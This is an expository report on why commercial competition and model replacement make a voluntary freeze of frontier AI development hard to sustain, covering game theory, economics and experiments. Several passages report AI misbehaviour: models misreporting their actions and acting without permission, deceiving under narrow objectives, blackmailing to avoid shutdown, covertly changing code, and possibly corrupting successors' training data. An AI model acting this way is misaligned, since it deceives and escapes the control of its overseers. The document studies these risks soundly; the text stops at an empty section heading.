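# Commercial release cadence and model replacement as obstacles to freezing AI development

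## What it would mean to freeze AI development at a trusted model

Freezing AI development at a trusted model means continuing to run that model while training no successor to it, with no set end date. A successor is a newly trained model intended to replace or outperform an existing one. A model is trusted when people have tested and observed its behaviour enough that its developer or a regulator is willing to rely on it. The idea of a freeze comes from the debate on how to make advanced AI safe. The few frontier developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest capability yet reached and replace them every few months. Each successor may behave differently from the model before it, so its developer has to test it afresh. A developer could freeze alone, without a law or a treaty, but its competitors could carry on, which is the main reason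 to doubt that a voluntary freeze would last.

"Open-ended" means that the freeze has no set date for ending, though it could end when a condition is met. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the closest thing to a formal version, an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would halt advances in dangerous capabilities and preserve access to current, safe applications until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. A voluntary freeze would have much the same aim but no enforcement.

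Several milder measures are easy to confuse with a freeze. In a pause, a developer temporarily stops some training, testing or release but intends to resume. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller training continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer that slows down still trains successors, with longer gaps or more checks between them. A delayed release changes only when customers get a model that already exists.

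### The life of a model, and where a freeze could apply

A model's development begins with pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. This produces a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then adjusts the weights to shape the model's skills and conduct. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides what follows into stages by who has access. During research, the company trains and tests a model inside isolated computing environments. In internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work, and in external deployment, the public can use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one of these stages to the next. Much later, the developer deprecates the model by announcing the date on which it will be withdrawn.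 On that date the model is retired and stops answering requests.

A developer can start using a model internally well before the public hears of it. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools. The company published the model's *System Card* (2026), which describes tests and risks, six weeks later on 7 April. Even then, only certain customers could use Mythos Preview, while Anthropic was using it heavily for coding and generating data.

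The effect of a freeze depends on where in this sequence the developer stops. A developer that gives up only pretraining can still put an old base model through new rounds of reinforcement learning and end up with a system that behaves quite differently, so a freeze has to cover post-training as well. If the developer gives up only releases, training, testing and internal use all continue, and outsiders cannot see its most capable model. The developer also has to keep the trusted model running instead of retiring it on the usual schedule.

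Halting releases would do little to freeze AI development, as Anthropic's "Model 2" shows. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its staff still used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and found it noticeably better than the best released model at many internal tasks. Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, and customers could not have seen this internal work from the list of available models.

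Developers also use models internally to help train the next ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internally deployed models by the privileged work they do, such as AI research, generating training data and evaluating other models. It cites Anthropic's figure of a fourfold mean gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview. It also warns that a misaligned model (one that doesn't behave as its developers intend) could corrupt its successors' training data. Outside oversight of internal deployment is limited. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) found that governance of it appeared to be absent altogether. Charnock and colleagues describe newer reporting duties in California and the European Union, but these leave open exactly what a developer must disclose.

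In one variant, the laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else would get access to it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested this in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), as a challenge to companies that say they worry about AI improving itself. Howard does not want a slowdown. The proposal would be only a partial freeze, because the leading laboratory could still train successors with its older models and human staff.

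### Why trust does not pass automatically to a successor

A developer learns about one particular set of weights through months of testing and everyday use. The developer then has to argue how far that knowledge applies to the next set, and the companies' own documents show them doing so case by case. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic made a case about the risks of Claude Opus 4 and extended it to the closely related Opus 4.1, but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

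In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than a month before. According to Maxwell Zeff of the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the new model was less honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. Although the two models came from the same company and family, only new testing revealed that the later one was less trustworthy.

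Some of the evidence for trusting one model carries over to the next. Axios reported in *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) that much of Anthropic's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 came from its resemblance, in training and behaviour, to earlier models that many people had used without signs of intentional misbehaviour. Yet when researchers told Opus 4.6 to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly, it was in some tests more willing to manipulate or deceive than its predecessors. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) again argued partly from experience with earlier models, but acknowledged as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Experience with earlier models is therefore reasonable evidence when the step to a new model is small but poor evidence when it is large, and a developer may not know how large the step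 is until it has trained the new model.

Safety tests can also become less informative as models improve. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability. Anthropic also did not run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it had no plans to release the model, according to Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It concedes that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to bring this documentation up to the standard of aviation or nuclear power.

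All this might call only for longer testing of each successor. Some people go further because of a general argument about time, which Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, made in a 2026 essay on what he calls capability restraint. He argues that safety research takes time, and that developers will fail if they don't have enough of it at each stage to make sure the next stage's systems are safe. He takes seriously the possibility that failure would mean human extinction. Handing the research to AI systems helps, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but the time available still matters.

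Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a single developer can restrain itself. It can "burn a lead", using its advantage over rivals to work on safety for as long as the lead lasts, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. An open-ended freeze by one company eventually amounts to dropping out. The company could still publish safety research that benefits everyone, and might have more resources for it, but the remaining firms would keep creating the risk it wanted to avoid. Carlsmith therefore puts more weight on collective restraint, and is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation.

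He does not advocate a freeze. He warns against picturing restraint as one long stop, and prefers a system in which developers must meet safety standards at each new level of capability and may proceed once they do. He thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and impossible to sustain anyway. His essay supports the premise that safety work needs time, but not the conclusion that training should stop permanently at a particular model.

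The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, argues for stopping AI development soon because nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous, and compares the present course to driving towards a cliff in fog. *The Closing Window*, a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, adds a practical reason not to wait, since the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could each make later restraint much harder.

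### Objections to the goal itself

Even a freeze that everyone kept would have drawbacks, and the largest may be the loss of the benefits that better models would have brought. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that considers only people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen their lives, those who die during a delay lose the extra years. By this reasoning, delay is worthwhile only while it reduces the risk from AI faster than people die of other causes, and Bostrom concludes that a few years is about the longest delay that people alive today should want. This holds even if the initial risk is 99%, because the value of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls.

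Carlsmith redoes the calculation with different inputs. He assumes that an individual has a 0.75% chance of dying each year (about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people) and that a catastrophe other than AI has a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations receive. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. Bostrom puts the individual risk at 2.5%, more than three times as high, and much of the disagreement comes from that number and from whether future people count. The calculation favours delay only while the delay is making AI safer, so it would soon stop favouring a freeze during which nobody learned how to make a successor safe.

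Advocates reply that the loss would be smaller than it looks. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for "tool AI", systems that do not combine high capability with generality and autonomy. He writes that people have barely begun to exploit the models they already have, and that we may "lose surprisingly little". Carlsmith expects the trade-offs to be more severe. Both could be right, because existing models may have years of unused value and still be unable to do what their successors could.

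A trusted model may also have undiscovered faults. A year after a first report on AI agents that resorted to blackmail in simulations to avoid being shut down, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four further kinds of failure in frontier models, including covertly changing code and helping users commit fraud. Because the scenarios were staged and high-stakes, they are little guide to how often models behave this way in ordinary use, but they do show that researchers keep finding new faults. Developers can also become less confident. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A freeze rules out the usual remedy of training a better model. However, it spares the developer the unknown faults that a successor brings,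 and the developer can still build safeguards around the faults it knows about.

A frozen model would also become outdated, because its built-in knowledge ends where its training data end. Web search can supply recent news and prices, but it is a weaker substitute for training when a task requires fluency in a programming language or medical technique that appeared later. The problem is small at first and grows every year.

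*We need a hardware moratorium now*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, between a few months and a year and a half behind the frontier. If the leading companies froze and the makers of open-weight models did not, criminals' tools would catch up with the defenders' best system and then pass it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of a frozen leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow if the leaders stopped contributing to it, or quicken as AI takes over more of the research. A rival frontier developer, with computing power comparable to the leader's, would need far less time. This seems to me the most serious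 of the objections, because it gets worse the longer a freeze lasts.

### Frozen weights and a frozen service

A developer can reduce some of these disadvantages by freezing only the weights and continuing to improve everything around them. Customers use a service that combines the weights with instructions, filters, monitoring, software tools and the computers that run them. For example, Anthropic (2026) describes two products, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, in their system card as two configurations of a single new model.

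A good deal of safety work already takes place in this outer layer. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI had extended a system of classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, adding an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. A developer could add a similar system to a frozen model, along with better search tools to offset its ageing knowledge. It could also lower prices through faster chips and more efficient software. But some problems can't be fixed from outside the model. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI changed one model's training after finding that it retained instructions less reliably during long tasks. Other fixes in the same round consisted of monitoring and new tests, and only these would have been available under a freeze.

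The outer layer can also fail without any change to the weights. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on a large body of conversations between Anthropic's contractors and its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Adding tools can create new risks too, because a model that gains the ability to send email or spend money can do harm that earlier tests never covered. A developer that froze its weights would therefore still have to re-examine the service after each change, though it would already know how the model tends to behave.

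Companies might not keep to a freeze even if it were desirable. All the frontier developers might prefer that everyone stopped, yet each might still gain by resuming training, because it would win customers if the others kept to the freeze and avoid losing them if the others did not. When developers face these incentives, a voluntary freeze is unstable.

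## Game theory and economics: when a freeze holds and when it breaks

Two developers that would each profit from resuming training may still keep to a freeze if they expect to go on competing for years. Each can respond to a breach by resuming too, so a developer that cheats gains at first but loses later. Game theorists call this a repeated game, and it gives an exact condition for a stable freeze. That condition depends heavily on the detection lag, the time between a developer secretly resuming work and the others finding out. Economists have long studied the related problem of when a company prefers to keep selling an old product even though no agreement stops it from launching a new one.

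### A freeze as a repeated game

Suppose two developers have both frozen development and each earns R per period, such as a month. If one secretly resumes training, it takes customers from its frozen rival and earns T per period. After n periods the rival finds out and resumes too, and from then on each earns P, where T > R > P. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a unit of profit next period.

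A developer that keeps to the freeze earns R for ever, which is worth R/(1 − d) today. A developer that cheats earns T for n periods, worth T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d), and then P for ever, worth dⁿP/(1 − d). Keeping to the freeze is at least as profitable when R ≥ T(1 − dⁿ) + dⁿP, which rearranges to

dⁿ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The top of the fraction is the extra profit per period from cheating, and the bottom is the fall in profit once the rival responds. If R = 10, T = 16 and P = 6, the fraction is 6/10. The freeze then holds when d is at least 0.6 if a rival would notice cheating after one period. If the rival would need three periods, d must be at least 0.84, the cube root of 0.6. A penalty that cuts the cheat's payoff to 12 changes the fraction to 2/6 and lowers the three-period minimum to 0.69.

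| Detection lag | Required d when T = 16 | Required d when T = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 3 periods | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 6 periods | 0.92 | 0.83 |

These thresholds are easier to meet than they look. A company that discounts future profits at 10% a year has a monthly discount factor of about 0.992. With T at 16, it would keep to the freeze even if its rival took five years to notice a breach. If cheating tripled its payoff to 30, it would still keep to the freeze with a detection lag of nearly two years. The payoffs are invented, but they suggest that ordinary commercial impatience would not break a freeze. A freeze is more likely to fail because one of the model's other assumptions is wrong: the contest may not continue after the breach, the developers may not gain equally from stopping, or the rival may not respond.

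### Decisive leads and unequal positions

A secret lead might end the contest if, for example, a developer used AI to speed up its own research and got so far ahead that its rival could never catch up. The rival's response would then come too late, and the cheat would go on earning T. If each period of undetected work brings a chance h of such a lead, the condition becomes [d(1 − h)]ⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The chance of a decisive win has the same effect as impatience, because the rival can punish cheating only if the contest is still going. With a 5% chance each month, the company that could tolerate a five-year lag can tolerate only about eight months, and with a 10% chance, about four. Winning outright would presumably be worth more than T, which would shorten these times further.

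People disagree about whether AI development has a finish line. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, considered the possibility of a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead but none wins permanently. They also noted that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a game played once, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. A freeze is thus easiest to sustain among companies that expect a long, ordinary commercial rivalry. It is hardest to sustain among those that expect a decisive breakthrough soon, and frontier developers often talk as though they do.

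The example also gives both developers the same payoff from freezing, although a freeze fixes their ranking. The leader keeps the best model on the market, while the laggard gives up its chance of overtaking. Suppose the leader earns 13 under a freeze and the laggard 7, with the other payoffs unchanged. The fraction falls to 0.3 for the leader and rises to 0.9 for the laggard. With a 5% monthly chance of a decisive lead, the leader would keep to the freeze with a detection lag of up to 20 months, but the laggard would cheat if the lag reached two months. If the laggard earned less under the freeze than in an open race, it would not stay in the freeze however patient it was. Because a freeze needs every participant's consent, whether it lasts depends on the developer with the least to gain.

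One remedy is to let the developer that is behind train up to the leader's level before both stop. But this makes a violation of the freeze harder to respond to, because a developer has less time to react to an equal rival than to one far behind.

### The time available for a response

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculated how this response time changes during a pause agreed between two countries. In the game, inspectors discover a secret advance at a random time rather than after a fixed lag, and more spending on monitoring makes discovery more likely. A discovery is useful only if it comes within the response window. If the follower cheats, that window is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus any delay in restarting. To deter cheating, the chance of discovery within the window must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same fraction as before. That is 32%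 in Gan's main example, and would be 60% with payoffs of 16, 10 and 6. A threat can therefore deter cheating even when inspectors would probably not discover it in time. But a country that did cheat at the 32% threshold would succeed about two times in three.

The time available to catch a cheating country shrinks because both countries keep installing computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumes at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but only 8.6 months if it resumes after a year and 5.7 months if it resumes after two. Catching it in time therefore requires more monitoring as the pause goes on, and at 18.9 months that monitoring starts to cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from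 the start. Verified safety research by both sides makes cooperation more valuable, which extends the agreement to 25.5 months.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan assumed the national payoffs and treated a temporary lead in capability as decisive, even though in the main example the original leader would still reach the final milestone first. The trend is more reliable than the dates. If a freeze stops training but not hardware growth, a secret restart becomes faster each year, so monitoring that is adequate at first will later be too weak. This is a particular problem for a freeze with no end date.

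The same calculations show that equalising the competitors would make a freeze harder to maintain. A follower six months behind normally needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Catching up normally takes longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress, in Gan's calibration, from absorbing the leader's ideas, and it has less to absorb as the gap closes. A leader that froze alone would therefore keep its position for longer than the six months of its original lead, but would still lose it.

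The threat to resume must also be believable. In Gan's game, a country that discovers a breach restarts only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the extra cost and risk of catastrophe. So the more dangerous a company thinks racing is, the less reason its rivals have to believe that it would race in response. A company would also be slow to restart if it had dismissed its training staff or switched its chips to serving customers.

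### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

A developer gets 16 if it races while the other freezes, 10 if both freeze, and 6 if both race. A single round of this game is a prisoner's dilemma if a developer that freezes alone gets less than 6. If that payoff, S, is 2, racing is the better choice whatever the other developer does, since 16 is more than 10 and 6 is more than 2, even though both would be better off if both froze. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each player does best by cooperating if the other does too. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each hunter would do better to stay if the others stayed, and leaves only out of fear that they won't.

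A large enough penalty for cheating turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If racing while the rival freezes yields only 9, a developer that is sure its rival will freeze prefers to freeze too and get 10. If p is the chance that the rival freezes, freezing is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) and racing is worth 9p + 6(1 − p), so freezing is better only when p is above 80%. Raising S, the payoff for freezing while the rival races, from 2 to 5 lowers that threshold to 50%. Guaranteed government contracts for a developer that has stopped could perhaps do this. Protecting developers that freeze can therefore help as much as penalties for cheating.

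Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, used the same kind of payoff table to identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust one another, joint restraint brings large gains, being let down does little harm, betraying others gains little, and a race would hurt everyone. They regarded the stag hunt as the easier problem, since any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but not the other way round. Repetition also helps, because the fear of retaliation makes betrayal less valuable and brings the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma closer to those of a stag hunt. This happens when the condition on dⁿ holds. Each developer then wants to freeze as long as it expects the other to, but a race remains possible if each expects the other not to freeze, as in Gan's game.

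Askell and colleagues' conclusions are somewhat optimistic when applied to a freeze. They used "cooperation" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, which they pointed out companies could do while competing on everything else. A freeze requires companies to give up the main thing they compete on. That lowers R and widens its gap with T.

Beliefs about danger also affect which game the developers are playing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, challenges the usual comparison and has sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Using the payoffs above, suppose that racing alone would earn 16 if all went well and nothing after a catastrophe, and that a joint freeze is safe. Racing is then worth less than the freeze's 10 once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 37.5%. A developer that puts the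 risk at 50% sees a stag hunt, while one that puts it at 5% sees a prisoner's dilemma. The less worried developer will cheat, and the more worried one, knowing this, has little reason to freeze. Askell and colleagues also warned that cooperation becomes harder when companies perceive the risks differently.

### Racing without an agreement

If a freeze fails or never begins, developers are in a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would then sacrifice. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's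 success is worth 1 minus the teams' "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, winning depends more on capability than on skipping precautions.

The three researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. They did this for three cases, according to what the teams know about capabilities. With µ set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

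| | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them raise the danger. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions just enough to stay ahead, whereas a team without that knowledge has no known lead to protect. When µ and enmity are both low, however, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% if everyone's capability is public and 78% if each team knows only its own. The risk is still lowest when no team knows any capability, including its own.

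This finding complicates the case for openness. Inspectors who check that a developer has stopped training may also reveal how close it is to its rivals, and if the freeze then collapsed, the race would resume among better-informed competitors. The theory of repeated games favours fast detection, but both results can be satisfied if inspectors confirm that training has stopped without publishing what each developer's models can do. Armstrong and colleagues studied a single race in which nobody could stop or make an agreement, so their result identifies a possible side effect of inspection and is not an argument against it. They also acknowledged that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

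The Anh Han of Teesside University and several co-authors have studied similar races with evolutionary models. In these models, teams copy strategies that earn more, so profitable strategies spread without any team having to calculate perfectly. In the basic set-up, which *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) also uses, safe teams pay a cost in each round, while unsafe teams pay nothing, move faster and risk a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) gives the payoffs for any number of teams. Teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and an unsafe team earns nothing in a round if it is caught.

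Suppose two teams share a market worth 4 per round, safety costs each team 1, and an unsafe team moves one and a half times as fast as a safe one. If both teams are safe, each earns 1. If one cuts corners, it takes 60% of the market and earns 2.4, while its rival's profit falls to 0.6. Ignoring disasters and any final prize, cutting corners is less profitable than staying safe only if the chance of exposure is above 58% in every round.

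*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) found that penalising every developer who takes risks can make society worse off, because some fast development is worth its risks. It proposed letting developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, with penalties only for signatories that break it. In a short race, this produced good outcomes in every scenario the researchers considered, whether other developers or an institution imposed the penalties. The result is encouraging for a freeze that developers may choose to join, but it depends on penalties for those who join and then leave.

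Developers may race for a prize that they expect to be harmful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work). In the model, firms race when the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving the goal has negative expected value for them. A company's continued participation is therefore weak evidence that its leaders think the race is worthwhile. Commitment devices (ways for firms to bind themselves in advance), mergers and limits on resources can improve matters in some circumstances.

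### When a company would rather keep its old model

The models so far assume that a developer wants a successor. But training one is expensive, and the successor takes customers from an AI model that already makes money. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist protected from competition has less reason to innovate than a firm in a competitive industry. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, explains that the monopolist gives up its existing profit when it introduces the new technology, so it gains only the difference between the new profit and the old, while a competitive firm has little or no profit to give up. Economists call this the replacement effect.

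Suppose a developer earns 100 from its current model, and a successor would earn 130 and cost 50 to train. A secure monopolist would keep the old model, because it would spend 50 to earn only 30 more. But if a rival would otherwise take all the developer's customers, the old model would earn nothing, so the successor adds 130 and the developer trains it. Even a 20% chance of losing everything by keeping the old model is enough for the successor to break even, because the developer can then expect to earn only 80 from it and the successor adds 50. A certain loss of a fifth of its revenue would have the same effect.

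The main economic problem with a voluntary freeze is that the same company, with the same costs and the same trusted model, would freeze for purely commercial reasons if it felt safe from rivals and would replace the model if it did not. An agreement that removed most of the threat from rivals could make the freeze partly self-sustaining, because each company would save the cost of training. Even then, a small remaining risk of losing customers could restart the race.

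Later economists disagreed about how incumbents respond when rivals can innovate too. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist and a newcomer bidding for an exclusive patent on a successor product. Suppose the incumbent would earn 130 with the patent, but if the newcomer won it, the newcomer would earn 60 and the incumbent 50. The newcomer would pay up to 60 for the patent, and the incumbent up to 80, because keeping the newcomer out protects its monopoly. The incumbent therefore innovates first. Gilbert notes in his survey that this result depends on several strong assumptions, including that the highest bidder is practically certain to win and that the patent gives perfect protection.

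Jennifer Reinganum reached the opposite conclusion in 1983 by assuming that research is uncertain, so that spending more raises a firm's chance of succeeding first but does not guarantee it. The incumbent keeps earning its old profits until some firm succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry than a challenger with no such profits to lose. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, a reply to Gilbert and Newbery, Reinganum (1984) concluded that the incumbent would therefore win the new patent less than half the time. Her result is strongest for innovations that make the old product worthless. Gilbert reports that when the old technology remains a close substitute, it is easy to construct examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as a potential entrant.

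AI does not fit either account exactly. Training is uncertain, as Reinganum assumed, but no patent stops several developers from reaching the same level of capability. According to Gilbert, competition generally lowers each firm's incentive to invest when rights are not exclusive, because more firms share the gains. That might slow the pace of releases, but it would not protect a developer that stopped. AI models are also new products, whereas Arrow was writing about cheaper ways to make an existing one. A monopolist can sell a new product alongside the old and charge more to the customers who value quality most, as developers do with their large and small models. In the market that *Product Innovation Incentives* analyses, this gives a monopolist a stronger reason to innovate than a competitor would have, if the new product is better. A monopoly over frontier AI would therefore not guarantee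 a freeze.

A large lead can also allow a company to ease off. In some of the patent races that Gilbert describes, a follower that has fallen far enough behind gives up, and the leader can carry on as if it were alone. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* discusses the possibility that even a tiny lead has this effect when whoever spends most is certain to succeed. Followers are less likely to give up when research is uncertain. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, which Gilbert also covers, laggards sometimes invest more than leaders, who rely on what they have already learned. A leader that announced a freeze would be cutting back further than these leaders do, and might well bring back rivals that had given up.

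### Disk drives and processors

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) tests the replacement effect using data on hard disk manufacturers from 1981 to 1998, when smaller drives were replacing larger ones. It uses a statistical model of firms' decisions to enter, leave or adopt the new format to simulate what would have happened if they had ignored particular incentives. Established firms adopted new formats more slowly than newcomers, even though they could do so more cheaply and had strong reasons to move before their rivals. Their reluctance to undercut their own products explains at least 57% of the gap.

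In a 2013 draft of the study, Igami pooled data on five generations of disk drives and found that only about half of the established manufacturers ever moved to a new generation. Those that did adopted it about two years later than the newcomers, and the rest gradually disappeared as demand for the old drives shrank. Existing profits can therefore delay replacement considerably, even in a competitive industry, but the delay did not protect the firms that chose it. Disk formats also lasted for years. A two-year delay would leave a company much further behind in a market where models change every few months.

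Evidence from processors is harder to reconcile with Arrow's argument. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimated that without AMD, its main competitor, Intel would have kept improving its personal computer chips, and 4.2% faster than it did with competition, although higher prices would have cost consumers $12 billion a year.

This is probably because chips are durable. Someone with a working processor doesn't need another until a better one comes along, so a monopolist competes with all the chips it has already sold. If it stopped improving them, it would sell only to new customers and to people replacing broken machines.

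Most customers of frontier AI rent it, by subscription or by usage, and this strengthens both halves of the replacement argument. A subscriber who is satisfied with an old model pays again next month, so a secure monopolist would not need a successor merely to keep its income. In this respect a rented model is closer to Arrow's case than to Intel's, and the finding that a monopolist keeps innovating does not carry over directly. A developer with competitors, however, has more need to replace its model when customers rent, because a subscriber who prefers a rival's model can leave at the end of the month, while a computer owner who prefers a rival's chip may wait years to replace the machine.

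Goettler and Gordon also found that their main result could reverse. Competition speeds up innovation when buyers care a great deal about quality and little about price, or when the market is growing fast. The AI market is growing fast. If its customers also choose mainly on quality, rivalry between developers will shorten the life of each model and make a freeze harder to keep.

### Simulation games and laboratory experiments

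Nobody can run a controlled trial of a freeze among real frontier developers, so researchers have tried games and experiments. Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018, lets participants explore possible futures for AI and aims to raise their awareness of catastrophic risks. For *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a specialist in gathering expert judgement asked the game's three senior facilitators what decision-makers need to know about the next ten years and how running the games had changed their views. Such exercises can reveal moves and misunderstandings that a payoff table leaves out. But they are poor evidence of how often a freeze would fail, because the findings rest on three people's recollections and a game meant to teach players about danger may influence how they behave.

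The laboratory experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives more precise evidence about a narrower question. The researchers recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The leader at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it.

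Unsafe choices also carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The probability of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that personal attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants often chose unsafe development even in the 90% group.

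Rivals' behaviour predicted participants' choices better. When two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. This fits the theory that a laggard is the player most likely to break a freeze, but the evidence is weaker, because the effect of race position was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, so both need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

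Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model of the experiment. When the maximum risk was low, always playing unsafe did well. When it was 90%, the only stable strategy was to start safe and then copy the opponent's last move. In theory, then, a large enough private penalty can support conditional restraint, but the participants played no more safely at 90% than at 60%. People may respond more readily to an immediate rival than to a penalty that might come later. If so, a freeze would depend more on reassuring each developer about its rivals than on increasing the penalty.

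This task differs from a company's decision to stop training. Participants played for a few rounds, risked only their own earnings and had no investors or regulators. More than half came from South Africa or Poland. They could not talk to each other, sign an agreement or stop the race. The experiment therefore measures how competitive pressure passes from one player to another. A follow-up that allowed binding agreements would test a freeze more directly.

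Researchers have since had frontier language models play the same race, both with two companies and with more. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that the models followed more extreme policies than people did, so they are unreliable stand-ins for human executives in such studies. The result could also matter if companies begin to let their AI systems decide how fast to develop.

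## Counts of model releases and how long a leading model stays ahead

A leading developer that freezes while its rivals keep training will eventually lose first place, and the sooner that happens, the more the freeze hurts it. Release records give a rough idea of how long that takes. Since early 2024, the leading model has typically stayed ahead for about seven weeks. Developers release new models far more often than in 2023, but estimates of the current rate differ more than tenfold, depending on what counts as a new model.

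### Four counts of the same industry

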